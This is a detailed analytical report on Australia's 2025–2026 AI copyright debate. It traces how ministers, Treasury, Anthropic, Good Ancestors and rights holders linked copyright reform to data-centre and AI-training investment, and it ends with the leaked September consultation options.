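A journalist linked the two policies at the launch of the data centre expectations on 23 March, telling the ministers that Anthropic regarded copyright law as a hurdle to coming to Australia and asking when the government would settle the question. Charlton answered, according to Ayres's transcript, *Press conference announcing Data Centre Expectations*.

Charlton said the government was not considering weakening copyright law, but that "the status quo is not working" because foreign companies were copying Australian material every day. He wanted creators to get value for their work, and said Rowland was in charge of the process.

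Charlton's complaint that developers copy Australian works overseas without paying could support several different changes. A government could strengthen enforcement, try to bring the copying onshore under a paid scheme, or conclude, as Scott Farquhar had in 2025, that creators would lose little from an exception. Charlton did not say which he had in mind, and his answer did not link copyright to investment, although the question had.

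Rights holders perceived a threat. Crikey's *Copyright Laws Must Change in AI Age, Claims the Government* (2026) reported the next day that creative groups had been resisting changes to the law in meetings with Charlton's office. If so, copyright was already being discussed in the industry portfolio as well as in Rowland's consultation.

Later that week, the creative and media industries held an event at Parliament House to argue for licensing. According to ARIA's *Australia's creative and media sectors unite at Parliament House* (2026), Rowland told attendees that there were no plans to weaken copyright over AI and that she was "extremely proud" to have ruled out the exception. Charlton told Sky News that copyright holders should receive compensation.

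Ministers therefore agreed publicly that AI companies should pay, and said they preferred the companies to negotiate licences with rights holders. They had not said whether Parliament should create a new scheme to help. It was also unclear how well negotiation was working. ARIA cited deals such as Google's with the news agency AAP as proof that licensing worked, but rights holders were telling reporters that no major technology company had approached them since the government refused the exception. Both claims could be true if the deals were older or involved other rights holders, but the rights holders' account still weakens ARIA's case.

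### How firm are the reports of a split?

*Labor Split Over Renewed Push for AI to Be Able to Harvest* (2026), published in The Age on 26 March, gave the most detailed account of a disagreement between ministers. It described a rift between those seeking global investment and those responsible for copyright and media. One anonymous senior government source placed Charlton, Ayres and Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino in the first group, and Rowland, Arts Minister Tony Burke and Communications Minister Anika Wells in the second.

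The source said the first group seemed happy to do "the bidding for big tech", which is an opponent's description of their motives. The newspaper also reported that Charlton had raised the possibility of overhauling the law partly to attract investment. The transcript of the 23 March press conference contains no such statement, though Charlton may have said it elsewhere that week.

Two days later, Armstrong (2026) was more cautious in *Is Labor Trusting Big Tech Too Much?*, an analysis for ABC News. Armstrong wrote that stakeholders believed there was a real division and that people saw it as running roughly along portfolio lines. Labor sources insisted that ministers agreed on more than they disputed and that none wanted a free-for-all. CAIRG was far from consensus.

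In July, Guardian Australia's *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws* cited senior Labor sources who said a split among ministers had delayed a decision. It placed Ayres, Charlton, Rowland and Burke on the same sides as The Age had. The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* also described the cabinet as "reportedly" split, which adds little independent support.

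Together, the reports make it likely that ministers disagreed, but they give much weaker evidence of what the disagreement was about. None of them quotes a minister calling for a free exception, and the dispute may have been over how far or how quickly to go with a paid scheme. The only Labor politician to criticise the technology companies sharply on the record was Ed Husic, a backbencher and former industry minister, who called the idea of giving them a free ride "a joke".

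In May, eighteen media and creative organisations, including News Corp, Nine and the Australian Writers' Guild, issued a joint statement against reopening the copyright rules, which suggests they saw this as a real danger.

### Did the strategy need AI training?

Most of what the government promised in the National AI Plan did not require training large models in Australia. Under the existing Copyright Act, small businesses could adopt AI tools, public servants could use a secure government platform and data centres could run foreign models. The plan's investment figures also came from a period when that Act was in force, and Knight Frank had ranked Australia second in the world without a copyright exception for AI training.

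The plan did include some model training. The department wrote that developing AI locally was in Australia's interests where it served national priorities, and that the country could export computing power and build its own models. But it saw Australia's advantage in specialised products for fields such as healthcare, farming and mining. Its main example was Harrison.ai, a Sydney company whose software reads X-rays and CT scans. Such a developer needs medical images much more than novels or songs, and privacy law may matter to it more than copyright.

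Charlton was more ambitious in his June speeches. He told the AFR AI Summit that Australia could either build an AI industry or rent one from abroad indefinitely. At the Sydney Institute he said that securing investment would win Australia the right to "influence and train the models" as well as to host services. But his list of what attracts data centre investors did not include copyright. He said their main fear was that a project costing billions could become stranded during its 30-year life, and that Australia's political stability addressed that fear.

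He also acknowledged the limits of data centres. Much of the equipment is imported, so they add less to GDP than one would expect from the investment totals, and a finished site employs few people. He said direct ongoing jobs alone would make a weak case for them. The stronger case is what Australians can do with the computing power, which gives a government a reason to care about AI training as well as construction.

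Charlton developed this argument in August in a podcast interview with Walker (2026), *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI*. He roughly estimated that, of each dollar customers spend on AI, 5 to 10 cents goes to energy, less than 10 cents to buildings and other infrastructure, 20 to 30 cents to chips, and the biggest share to the companies that own the models. He wanted Australia to use its strength in computing to move towards that more valuable part of the industry, and to have more national control at every level, including training.

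The interview is the best evidence that some ministers saw training AI models as part of the strategy, although it took place after the consultation options had taken shape. It also shows the limits of using a copyright change to pursue that strategy. If an American company trains a model in Queensland, it still owns the model and collects most of the revenue. Australia gets the data centre, the jobs that come with it and perhaps some expertise, which are the less valuable parts by Charlton's figures.

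He also described ways to gain more control that require less local training. Australians could run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on domestic machines, even if foreign companies had trained them. They could use several suppliers so that no single company could cut them off. Building specialised Australian models would involve training, and a workable licence could help with that because a small local developer cannot easily move its work to the United States.

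Guardian Australia reported in July that the government had been told large foreign AI companies saw copyright as a "main barrier" to investing in training in Australia. The report did not say that copyright stopped them from hosting models there. The government could pursue data centres and wider use of AI without changing the Copyright Act, but it had a reason to reconsider the Act if it also wanted those companies to train their largest models in Australia.

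## Anthropic's conditional investment and the offers to pay for permission, March to July 2026

The most detailed documents connecting copyright with investment concern Anthropic. Several government departments released them during 2026 under freedom of information law, with many passages redacted. They date mainly from the months when the company was looking for Australian data centre space, opening a Sydney office and negotiating a memorandum of understanding with the industry department. Most are officials' briefs for meetings or emails arranging them, so they are better evidence of what each side wanted than of what anyone agreed.

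### How copyright entered the talks

Copyright came up as early as November 2025, when a deputy secretary, Helen Wilson, described the attorney-general's copyright consultation in an email and supplied a contact in the Attorney-General's Department (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The industry department removed the recipient's name before releasing the email, but the subject line mentions a "collaborative arrangement", which fits the department's negotiations with Anthropic.

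In another set of emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), an adviser to Industry Minister Tim Ayres sent Anthropic the National AI Plan a day before its release. In February 2026 an adviser to Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, promised the company meetings on "investment barriers and opportunities". Anthropic was going to send the government a paper afterwards.

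Charlton met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at an AI summit in India on 18 February. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' brief for the meeting, *Bilateral* (2026), said that Australia wanted Anthropic to make "major investments" that benefited the country. Officials also wanted to understand the company's problems with Australian copyright, how these affected its business, and what alternatives it had explored "outside the Copyright Act". The government therefore planned to raise investment and copyright at the same meeting, but asking whether Anthropic could solve its problem without a change to the Act was not an offer to change it.

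On 4 March Anthropic wrote to Charlton's office under the subject line "Model training" to ask for a call about related issues. An adviser to Ayres took over the arrangements and suggested using part of a 12 March meeting already scheduled to discuss the memorandum. The department released an email labelled as a summary of that meeting but redacted nearly all of it, so it is not publicly known whether anyone there connected the memorandum with copyright.

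Later that month Anthropic said it was bringing copyright and data centre staff to Canberra and asked which officials might want to meet them. Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary, welcomed a meeting on copyright and offered to invite the Attorney-General's Department. Anthropic had not used the normal channel, as it was not a member of CAIRG, the government's copyright and AI reference group, and the Australian Treasury (2026) recorded that the company had made no submission to the Attorney-General's Department on copyright. Capital Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's Australian agenda* reported that Amodei was not expected to meet Attorney-General Michelle Rowland. Anthropic took its case first to the ministers who were seeking investment, and their department helped it reach the department responsible for copyright.

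Amodei met Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Ayres and Charlton on 1 April. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's brief for the ministers, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), lists encouraging Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia as the first aim. Officials suggested promoting the country's stability, renewable energy, land and skilled workers. They wrote that Anthropic had placed Australia high on its list for data centres outside the United States. The visible part of the brief covers copyright only as background, stating that the government had consulted and the attorney-general was considering what to do next.

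The memorandum contains no copyright clause. In the text the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released, Anthropic agrees to follow the government's data centre expectations and uphold Australian law. The two sides also plan to forecast what infrastructure "frontier AI development and deployment" would need in Australia, and development would presumably include training. The memorandum has no legal effect and promises Anthropic no special treatment in regulatory decisions, so it is not evidence of a formal exchange of copyright reform for investment. However, W.Media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment* cited a report that Anthropic had raised copyright with the data centre operators NEXTDC, AirTrunk and Canberra Data Centres.

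### What Treasury expected Amodei to say

Treasurer Jim Chalmers was due to see Amodei separately on the same day. Treasury officials finished a brief for Chalmers on 30 March, and it became public in July. According to *Mulling AI Investment, Anthropic Lobbied Australia on Copyright Law* (2026), an AFP news agency report in Asharq Al-Awsat, officials told Chalmers that Anthropic would say its investment in "AI model development capability" and associated infrastructure, such as data centres, was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings".

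This is the most direct official record of a company tying investment to copyright, but it is a forecast of what Amodei would say, not a record of what he said. It is also unclear what officials based it on. AFP reported that, according to the brief, Amodei had asked for the meeting to discuss barriers to AI training, "particularly copyright reform". Yet Anthropic's written request to Chalmers on 17 March, which the Australian Treasury also released, mentions safety, national security, the spread of AI and "opportunities for compute", but not copyright. Presumably the company had raised copyright with officials in some other way. Given its emails about model training that month, there is little reason to doubt the forecast.

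The condition applied to training models and to the associated infrastructure. The sentence does not say that Anthropic would refuse to run finished models in Australia. An *Australian Financial Review* (AFR) article that Treasury attached to the brief called copyright a hurdle to inference as well as training. The article relied on people familiar with Amodei's trip, and its claim about inference is hard to reconcile with a law that mainly affects training.

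Officials also recorded the company's reason. Mondaq's *The Copyright Stalemate Deepens As Albanese Centralises AI Policy* quotes them as writing that Anthropic wanted certainty about its liability to rights holders. It could negotiate with the larger ones, but claimed that a "long tail" of smaller owners made it hard to identify everyone and buy the rights. These would include the owners of millions of blogs, photographs and self-published stories, any of whom might sue.

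Anthropic had good reason to worry about liability. The Lawyer Mag notes that the company had agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle an American class action by authors over pirated books, or about US$3,000 for each of some 500,000 titles. The court in that case had found that training on lawfully acquired books did not infringe copyright, but that using pirated copies did.

The Lawyer Mag also emphasised that Anthropic was asking for clarity, not an outright exemption. The distinction matters little, because clarifying the existing duty to get permission would not help Anthropic with owners it could not find. Only a change in the law to cover those owners would help, such as a statutory licence, an extended collective licence or an exception. The public documents do not show which of these Anthropic preferred in April.

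Treasury officials recommended that Chalmers encourage Anthropic to keep negotiating licences with large rights holders under the existing law. They pointed out that the government had ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception and was consulting on other options. According to The Lawyer Mag, they also suggested referring Amodei to the Attorney-General's Department. This advice did not resolve how to license work from the many small rights holders, because licences from large owners do not cover it.

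Anthropic had also claimed that American law was settled and that fair use gave developers much more freedom than Australian law did. Treasury replied that the law was "not settled", counting 81 American lawsuits over AI and copyright in February 2026. The White House believed that training was lawful but had said in March that the courts should decide. Officials also noted that the British government had just backed away from its preferred option, an exception with an opt-out, partly because it lacked evidence about the effects.

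Treasury also considered obstacles other than copyright. Its brief mentions complaints about slow environmental and planning approvals, many of which state and local governments control, and a review of how to speed them up. The officials closest to the investment question understood Anthropic's condition, doubted part of the argument for it and advised the treasurer to keep the existing policy.

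### Where the US$15 billion came from

News reports often combined the Treasury brief with a figure of US$15 billion, which made it appear that Anthropic had told the government this exact sum depended on copyright. The figure comes from confidential tender documents that the AFR described on 5 July, about a week before the reports on the brief. According to Investing.com's summary, *Anthropic plans to buy 1.4-GW Australian data centre capacity, AFR reports* (2026), Anthropic wanted at least 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, in a project that could cost as much as US$15 billion. The industry describes the size of data centres by their electrical power, measured here in gigawatts. Anthropic hoped to start using at least 1 gigawatt by the end of 2027.

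W.Media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026) says Anthropic had estimated that a project of this size might need between US$12 billion and US$15 billion in debt and equity. Anthropic's credit rating was below investment grade, and it asked the bidders to explain how they would underwrite the financing. US$15 billion was therefore the top of a range for the whole project, and much of the money would probably have come from data centre developers and their lenders. "Anthropic's investment" is reasonable shorthand, since nobody would build the campus without a customer, but the company had not promised to spend that amount itself. It declined to comment to the AFR.

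The timing of the tender is also evidence of how strict the copyright condition was. Developers submitted their first proposals in March, five months after Rowland had refused an exception, and the shortlisted bidders met Anthropic executives in Canberra in April. Anthropic would have had little reason to go that far if it regarded Australia as closed without copyright reform. It may have expected the law to change before the end of 2027, or it may have wanted capacity for inference even if the law stayed the same. Its later lease in Queensland fits the second explanation better. But Mondaq describes the plan as making Australia Anthropic's second-largest training base after the United States, and the training did depend on copyright.

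In Capital Brief's *‘Turning point’: Anthropic’s Australian ambitions collide with copyright wall*, Belinda Dennett, chief executive of the lobby group Data Centres Australia, likened the amount of capacity to almost the entire existing Australian industry. She thought reliable energy, grid connections and planning approvals would decide whether it went ahead. The group's members profit from hosting any kind of AI work, so they have less reason than Anthropic to care whether a customer trains models or only runs them.

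The article attached to the Treasury brief reported that the technology industry had privately warned that the opportunity might close within 18 months. But The Next Web's *Australia’s AI copyright fight now has a datacentre price tag* quotes the Labor backbencher Ed Husic as saying Australia had "negotiating leverage" and warning against an impulse buy. The deadline deserves some scepticism because it came from the industry seeking the concession, although companies were choosing sites in several countries.

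### A paid permit and a separate fund

Meanwhile, someone else was offering the government a way to satisfy Anthropic's condition. Good Ancestors is a Canberra non-profit that describes its concern as fairness between generations, and much of its work is on the dangers of AI. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, published the proposal on 22 June in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026). It has two parts, an AI training permit and an AI public benefit fund, and would work roughly like this:

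1. A company that wants to train models in Australia obtains a permit and pays a fee into consolidated revenue, the government's general account.
2. The company meets the government's data centre expectations and any other conditions in the national interest. It also has to respect an opt-out for Australian rights holders.
3. In return, it gets legal certainty that copyright does not restrict its training, along with government help in getting electricity to new sites sooner.
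4. The government separately pays Australian creators and rights holders from a fund, which also draws on consolidated revenue. It decides the amount and the rules for sharing it.

The fund is modelled on the *Public Lending Right Act 1985*, under which the government compensates authors and publishers for sales they lose because public libraries stock their books. The permit would not let a company bypass technical protections such as paywalls, so a developer that wanted a newspaper's subscriber-only archive would still have to buy access.

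If novelists whose work is freely available online did nothing, a permit holder could copy their novels without paying them directly. They might receive money from the fund, but the amount would not depend on whether a particular developer had used their books. If they opted out, the permit would not cover their novels and the developer would need a licence. Because the fund would have its own rules, the government could still choose to pay them from it.

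Good Ancestors separated, or "decoupled", the two parts. In emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released, the organisation said this would help to solve constitutional problems and stop people from describing the fund as a licensing scheme in disguise. It did not identify the constitutional problems in the emails, but an obvious possible source is the link between a charge on users and payments to copyright owners, as in the failed levy on blank tapes.

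A separate fund also had a practical advantage, because it could pay authors without tracing whether their work was used in training. A scheme that pays owners according to use has to establish what is in each dataset, who owns it and who has objected. Sadler argued that Britain had got into difficulty by trying to resolve these questions together.

The third reason was political. Good Ancestors described a gridlock between AI companies and the copyright industry, and wanted the government to make a separate deal with each. The government could charge the companies whatever access to Australia was worth to them, in money or in commitments on energy and water, and support creators more generously than a licence would. Separate deals would also let a later government cut the fund while still collecting the fee.

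Sadler called the permit "the opposite" of a text-and-data-mining exception, arguing that an exception lets companies train without any obligations. The contrast is fair on payment, but the permit would still let a company copy works without asking their owners, as an opt-out exception does. Good Ancestors had been more candid when it wrote in a 25 March email that a deal benefiting both investment and creators would require "movement on a copyright training exemption". Its scheme is best understood as an opt-out exception for companies that pay a fee and accept conditions. The permit would have answered Rowland's complaint that developers wanted Australian works for free, but not the complaint that they wanted them without permission.

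### Who received the proposal

The released emails show how the paper moved through the government in May, a month before its publication.

| Date in May 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 | Good Ancestors sent a draft to Charlton's office |
| 18 | It sent Charlton's office a revised version and told the office that the Attorney-General's Department had received it too |
| 19 | Good Ancestors and Charlton's office had an online meeting in their calendars |
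| 20 | Charlton's office introduced Good Ancestors to the adviser on copyright in the attorney-general's office |
| 21 | Good Ancestors sent that adviser the paper |

Some of the emails went to an address ending in "cs.pm.gov.au". Charlton is also cabinet secretary, and members of Charlton's staff use that address, so it does not by itself show that the Prime Minister's office received the proposal. The emails do not show that Albanese or the cabinet saw the paper, or that Charlton endorsed it. An introduction to another minister's office may mean support or may just pass the matter on. Still, an office responsible for attracting AI investment took a proposal for paid training permits to the office responsible for copyright, while both publicly maintained that the law would not be weakened.

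Good Ancestors had by then joined CAIRG and submitted the paper to the group's consultation. On 18 May it made small revisions to the paper, explaining decoupling more clearly, adding that an opt-out had to be practical for both sides, and calling the permit fee "tiered" instead of "variable", which had made it sound arbitrary.

Good Ancestors supported a copyright deal even though it usually wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Its role does not fit well into an account of American companies lobbying for a change and ministers trying to deliver it. It had campaigned for an Australian AI safety institute and for binding safety standards, and in May it organised a letter from more than 125 people calling for screening of synthetic DNA. In November 2025 it complained to Charlton's office that Anthropic had shown "no contrition" after a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model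 for hacking. In the March email, it called its support for the deal a "slightly uncomfortable landing" because of its usual position on regulation. It thought that the companies had the stronger arguments in this case, provided the government dealt with the main risks.

Its reasons went beyond construction spending. Sadler compared training to a fuel refinery and inference to a petrol station, and argued that only training would give Australia an important place in the industry. Sadler also thought hosting training would build the relationships Australia needed to keep its access to the most advanced models, which increasingly mattered to national security. A group worried about AI could sincerely want some training to happen where its own government could impose conditions.

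The proposal may still have been connected with the companies. Good Ancestors wrote its March brief for politicians and journalists because Anthropic was visiting. It told the attorney-general's office that it had examined in detail why licensing was a "red line" for AI companies, what their real timetables were and which other countries they could choose. It must have had some source of information about their position, and its proposed permit would have solved Anthropic's long-tail problem almost exactly. Nothing in the released emails shows that Anthropic wrote, commissioned or paid for the paper.

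Good Ancestors' involvement changes the account of who proposed what, but does little to separate copyright from investment. The group told the attorney-general's office that it had been examining whether copyright was a red line for AI investment in Australia. Its proposed permit was meant to bring AI training to the country, and it expected creators to benefit from the bargain.

### The "ultimate dirty deal"

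In late June, the office of independent senator David Pocock received a tip-off. Guardian Australia reported that it was about an industry push for a copyright carve-out. In return, AI companies would invest at least A$50 billion in data centres and contribute to a fund for creatives, supposedly worth A$350 million a year. Pocock called this the "ultimate dirty deal" and demanded that the government rule it out. On 1 July he told the Senate that selling out Australian creatives would be reckless.

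Accounts differ on whose plan it was. Guardian Australia described a proposal that industry had presented to ministers, while The Lawyer Mag described one under consideration at cabinet level. According to Lovelace, who writes the newsletter *Charting Gen AI*, Pocock accused the government itself of working on a "secret plan". Independent MP Sophie Scamps told Parliament of reports that the government was considering a cabinet proposal for a text-and-data-mining exception (Scamps, in *Adjournment debate on AI and the future of the arts*). The public evidence supports the weaker versions of the claim, in which industry made a proposal, better than the stronger ones, in which the cabinet was considering it or the government was working on its own plan.

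According to The Lawyer Mag, the government and the ministers Pocock had named rejected the account as inaccurate. The denial could mean that nobody had made such an offer, that the figures were wrong, or that the government had received a proposal and was not pursuing it. The emails show that Charlton's office had received a plan involving training, data centres and a fund for creators about six weeks before Pocock spoke in the Senate, but they do not show a deal.

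It is also uncertain whether Pocock's informant was describing the Good Ancestors plan. Sadler's article gives no figure for the investment or the fund, and under that plan the government would pay creators out of general revenue. Australasian Lawyer's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*, drawing on the AFR, says AI companies would pay into the fund each year, much like a subscription, in exchange for an exception. This may have been a separate offer from the companies or a garbled account of the same one. The A$50 billion is also more than twice the top estimate for Anthropic's project, which The Lawyer Mag converted to A$21.6 billion, so it probably covered more than one company or project.

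Sources disagree about the A$350 million too. Guardian Australia, The Lawyer Mag and The Next Web give it as a yearly amount, while Lovelace gives it as the value of the fund and does not say that it would recur. The first three may not be independent, since The Next Web relied on The Guardian's reporting. The AFR describes yearly payments, which makes an annual figure more likely but not certain.

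If the A$350 million was annual, the fund would have received the equivalent of 0.7% of the promised A$50 billion investment each year, or 7% (A$3.5 billion) over ten years. If it was a single payment, the total would be 0.7%. Pocock spoke of at least A$50 billion, so these percentages would be lower if the companies invested more.

The percentage makes the offer to creators look small, but it does not show whether the price was fair. Investors own the buildings and machines they pay for in a data centre and expect to profit from them, so their spending is not a payment to Australia as a contribution to the fund would be. The spending might also be spread over many years. A fair price would depend on what the works are worth to developers and what creators could have earned from licences, and neither has a fixed relationship to the cost of a data centre. The comparison also leaves out how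 many people would share the money and how much of the A$50 billion would have been invested without a change in the law.

### Control and price

Creative organisations objected to the fund in principle. Josephine Johnston, chief executive of Copyright Agency, argued that it would dismantle the system that rewards people for creative work and encourages them to do more. Mondaq and Australasian Lawyer quote her warning that creators' rights would be at "the whim of future governments' priorities" and depend on the technology industry's generosity. Creators applying to a fund have to accept what its rules provide, rather than refusing an offer and waiting for a better one as copyright owners can.

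Michael Miller, executive chairman of News Corp Australasia, did not accept that a fund was workable and told AI companies to negotiate directly with the owners of the content they wanted. He said the government had constantly assured his company that it supported such negotiations. Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young similarly said in the Australian Greens' *Australia Cannot Become a Dumping Ground for Big AI* (2026) that Anthropic should pay for copyrighted material "like everyone else does".

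Sadler's article had anticipated the argument for relying on licences. It argued that a company could sign every available licence and still be sued by owners it had been unable to identify or reach, and that if it used only material that was easy to license, its models would not be competitive. This is a fuller version of Anthropic's long-tail argument, and existing licensing deals do not answer it, because they cover large, organised collections. But the argument may support less than Sadler wanted. An extended collective licence would also cover owners who are hard to find, and would connect the payment to the use of their work.

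Sadler replied that creators would have more control than they had at the time. They had no effective way to object to training overseas, whereas a permit holder would have to respect an opt-out. But the opt-out would bind a company only as a condition of its permit. Unless the government extended that condition to training elsewhere, the company could leave a novel out when training a model in Queensland but use it when training one in Oregon.

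The opt-out would also help some owners far more than others. News Corp could withdraw its newspapers from the permit and license them itself, so it would keep much of its bargaining power. The many small owners, whose numbers were the reason for the permit, are the least likely to opt out.

The argument about price depends on Sadler's forecast that the scheme would deliver more money, to more creators, than direct licensing was likely to. That could well be true for someone with no realistic prospect of selling a licence, but the article contains no estimate of either amount. The comparison with libraries is also imperfect. A library normally buys a book before lending it, and the public lending right compensates the author for further sales that may be lost to lending. A permit holder could copy a freely available work without buying anything, so the fund would have to replace the original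 payment as well.

Foreign rights holders also had something to lose. IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), signed by the music licensing body APRA AMCOS and overseas groups, asked Albanese in July to reject the permit and the fund. The signatories wanted developers to obtain consent first and agree commercial terms freely with each owner, and they also objected on treaty grounds. Sadler's published outline offers the opt-out to Australian rights holders and the fund to Australian creators. An American or British publisher would have no evident claim to either, although a developer training in Australia would copy books from all over the world.

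## The July 2026 promise to artists and the September 2026 consultation documents

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a speech on AI at the University of Sydney. Newspapers had reported days earlier that Anthropic would make investment conditional on copyright. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) previewed the speech as a reply to the company and reported he would argue that the right guardrails attract business.

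In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese said the government was "serious about attracting frontier AI investment", meaning investment in the most advanced models. He wanted Australia to be more than "a data warehouse for AI products made overseas" and to have a stake in where AI was made. AI companies need land, energy and computing power, so he thought Australia could set its terms if it did so before they built their sites.

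Most of those terms concerned data centres. Albanese promised Australian Standards for AI that would turn the government's voluntary expectations from March into law. Large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and pay for any extra water infrastructure. He planned to seek the state premiers' agreement in August and bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027. He also set up an Office of AI in his own department that day to coordinate the work.

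He said these standards would make approvals clearer and faster, and so make Australia more attractive to investors. SBS News had quoted that passage as his answer to Anthropic, but the company's complaint was about copyright, which the passage does not deal with.

### The promise to artists

On copyright, Albanese said "not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs". He said writers, musicians, artists and journalists must keep ownership and control of their work, and that the law would make this explicit. He also said AI developers should not train models on Australian creative work or journalism "without the artist's control", including control over "the price and value of their work", and he called anything less theft.

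Albanese's promise went further than Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's refusal of a text-and-data-mining exception in October 2025, because he described what artists should be able to do under any law, while she had ruled out one kind of law. It was also less exact. He did not mention such an exception in the speech or use the words "permission" or "consent". An artist has control if a company must ask first, but arguably also has some control if the company may go ahead until the artist objects. The speech did not exclude the second arrangement, though few people hearing the word "theft" would have expected it.

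Albanese also said that no country had got this right yet, and that the best way to secure strong protection was for Australia to be "active and involved". Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors had similarly argued for the training permit, saying creators would have more control over training done under Australian conditions. On this view, attracting AI training and protecting artists support each other. But the companies Australia hoped to attract were asking for a weaker duty to get permission.

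The media release issued the same day, *AI in Australia's interests*, made a smaller promise. It repeated that no company should train on Australian creative works without the artist's control, but left out the sentence about price and value. It also described the planned framework as covering "large data centres and AI training". Albanese, Ayres and Charlton issued the release without Rowland, the attorney-general, although Albanese noted in the speech that she was present and running the copyright consultation.

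### Unlocking AI training

According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the new office is to design and legislate the standards and "unlock AI training in Australia". Industry Minister Tim Ayres, who works closely with the office, made the same case in his own words in interviews.

Slow approvals and scarce power delay data centres of every kind, but copyright is the main legal obstacle specific to training, so it is hard to see how the office could unlock training without dealing with it. In its next sentence, the department promises "strong copyright protections for Australian creators". Rowland had also paired the two aims in October 2025, when the Attorney-General's Department refused the exception in a release that referred to protecting creators "while unlocking new uses of copyright material".

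The government now linked copyright more closely to its data centre policy. In the National AI Plan of December 2025 it had discussed copyright as a harm to mitigate, and in March it had left payment for creative work out of its data centre expectations. From July, one office was responsible for coordinating data centre rules, AI training and copyright protection, working most closely with the two industry ministers. Rowland remained in charge of the copyright consultation.

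Ayres gave three interviews that show how the government hoped to reconcile the two aims. On the afternoon of the speech, Patricia Karvelas asked whether the promise to artists meant that a US$15 billion deal with Anthropic was no longer an option. Ayres did not answer directly in *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*. He said the government had ruled out a text-and-data-mining exemption and that copyright holders should be paid, then added that it was in every Australian's interest to "secure AI training". When Karvelas asked if he meant building a payment mechanism, he left that to Rowland.

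The next morning, in *Interview on ABC AM with Melissa Clarke*, Ayres said it was in Australia's "sovereign national interest" for training to happen in the country, so that Australians could shape it. In these interviews he argued for training mainly on grounds of security, resilience and influence over the technology, and said little about construction spending. These are still reasons to attract American companies, since they own the largest models, but a government with these aims may be willing to give up more for training than the construction spending alone would justify.

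The following week, in *Interview on Sky AM Agenda with Laura Jayes*, Ayres said copyright protections would stay "exactly as they are". He then said there was an opportunity to settle the question in a way that would deliver for copyright holders and also provide "a certain platform for investment", and that Rowland was working towards this outcome. Ayres, a senior minister, was publicly giving investment as one of two purposes of the copyright consultation. He was not the minister running it, but his statement is much better evidence of motive than an anonymous briefing or an opponent's guess.

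His two statements are hard to reconcile. If copyright protections stay exactly as they are, a developer training in Australia still needs permission from every owner, and Anthropic had said it could not get that. Jayes told him that rights holders wanted to make their own deals, but that Anthropic did not want individual deals because they would set a precedent around the world. Treasury had recorded a different reason for Anthropic's position, the difficulty of finding millions of small owners. Ayres told Jayes that it was a stalemate only "if there's not leadership from government". He did not say what the government would do to end it, and would not commit to finishing by the end of the year.

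After the speech, Hamilton Locke still listed statutory licensing, collective licensing and voluntary arrangements as the models under consideration, much the same choices as in the October 2025 consultation paper.

### The slides that Pocock tabled

The disclosure happened in September, but coverage continued for months, and some of it makes the disclosure look like an October event. Rowland's department showed the slides, titled "AI on Australian Terms", to rights-holder groups in September. Senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of them in the Senate on Tuesday 15 September, and the ABC was reporting on the leaked proposals by 16 September. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) retells the September disclosure and also mentions a television interview of 14 October. Foreign publishers and creative groups reacted to the disclosure in letters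 to Albanese in October and November.

On the morning Pocock tabled the slides, Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted copyright law to change before it would consider training models in Australia. The department had already shown its options to rights holders by then, so they cannot have been a response to that public statement, although this does not rule out a response to anything the company had said in private.

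Press accounts describe two options. Under the first that Information Age described, which can be called the deals option, an AI company could train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made financial deals with enough rights companies. "Unprotected" means that the owner has not taken steps to "digitally protect" the work, in the words of the slides, even if it is still in copyright.

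Under the other option, AI companies would sign deals with rights holders' organisations and collecting societies, which could also license works by non-members in the same industry. This is an extended collective licence, called the collective option here. Under both options, owners who did not want a work used for training would have to opt out by protecting it digitally.

IBTimes UK, drawing on the ABC's reporting, listed the options in reverse order and described them somewhat differently. It reported that under the collective option, AI companies would pay a central body or deal with the collecting societies. Under the deals option, they would need to make only a set number of deals, with "no further payment to creators". It also reported penalties for companies that ignored an opt-out and protections for Indigenous cultural knowledge, neither of which Information Age mentioned.

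Foreign opponents divided the proposals differently. The News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' association, described a safe harbour from copyright claims in exchange for "donations into a funding pool" or a set number of deals, and, as an additional proposal, extended collective licensing. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creative workers and businesses, listed statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and "licensing quotas". It noted that the government had released no legislative text.

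The accounts agree about the deals option, although none gives the number of deals. They differ on who would receive and distribute the money under the collective option. Most likely, the slides offered two routes, a central body and the collecting societies, and Information Age described only one of them. The difference would matter to creators because a collecting society bargains with the AI company on behalf of owners and answers to its members. A central body might only collect whatever the government required, much like the fund that Copyright Agency had objected to in July.

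### What the options would do

Under existing law, a company that wants to train AI in Australia on short stories from a novelist's personal website must first get permission. If the government adopted the deals option and set the required number of deals at 30, a developer could sign 30 agreements with newspaper groups, publishers and record labels, then copy the stories without asking or paying the novelist. Under the collective option, a writers' society could license the stories along with its members' work, even if the novelist belonged to no collecting society. The novelist would have a claim to a share of the fee if the society could find the novelist. Under either option, the novelist could keep the stories out by digitally protecting them.

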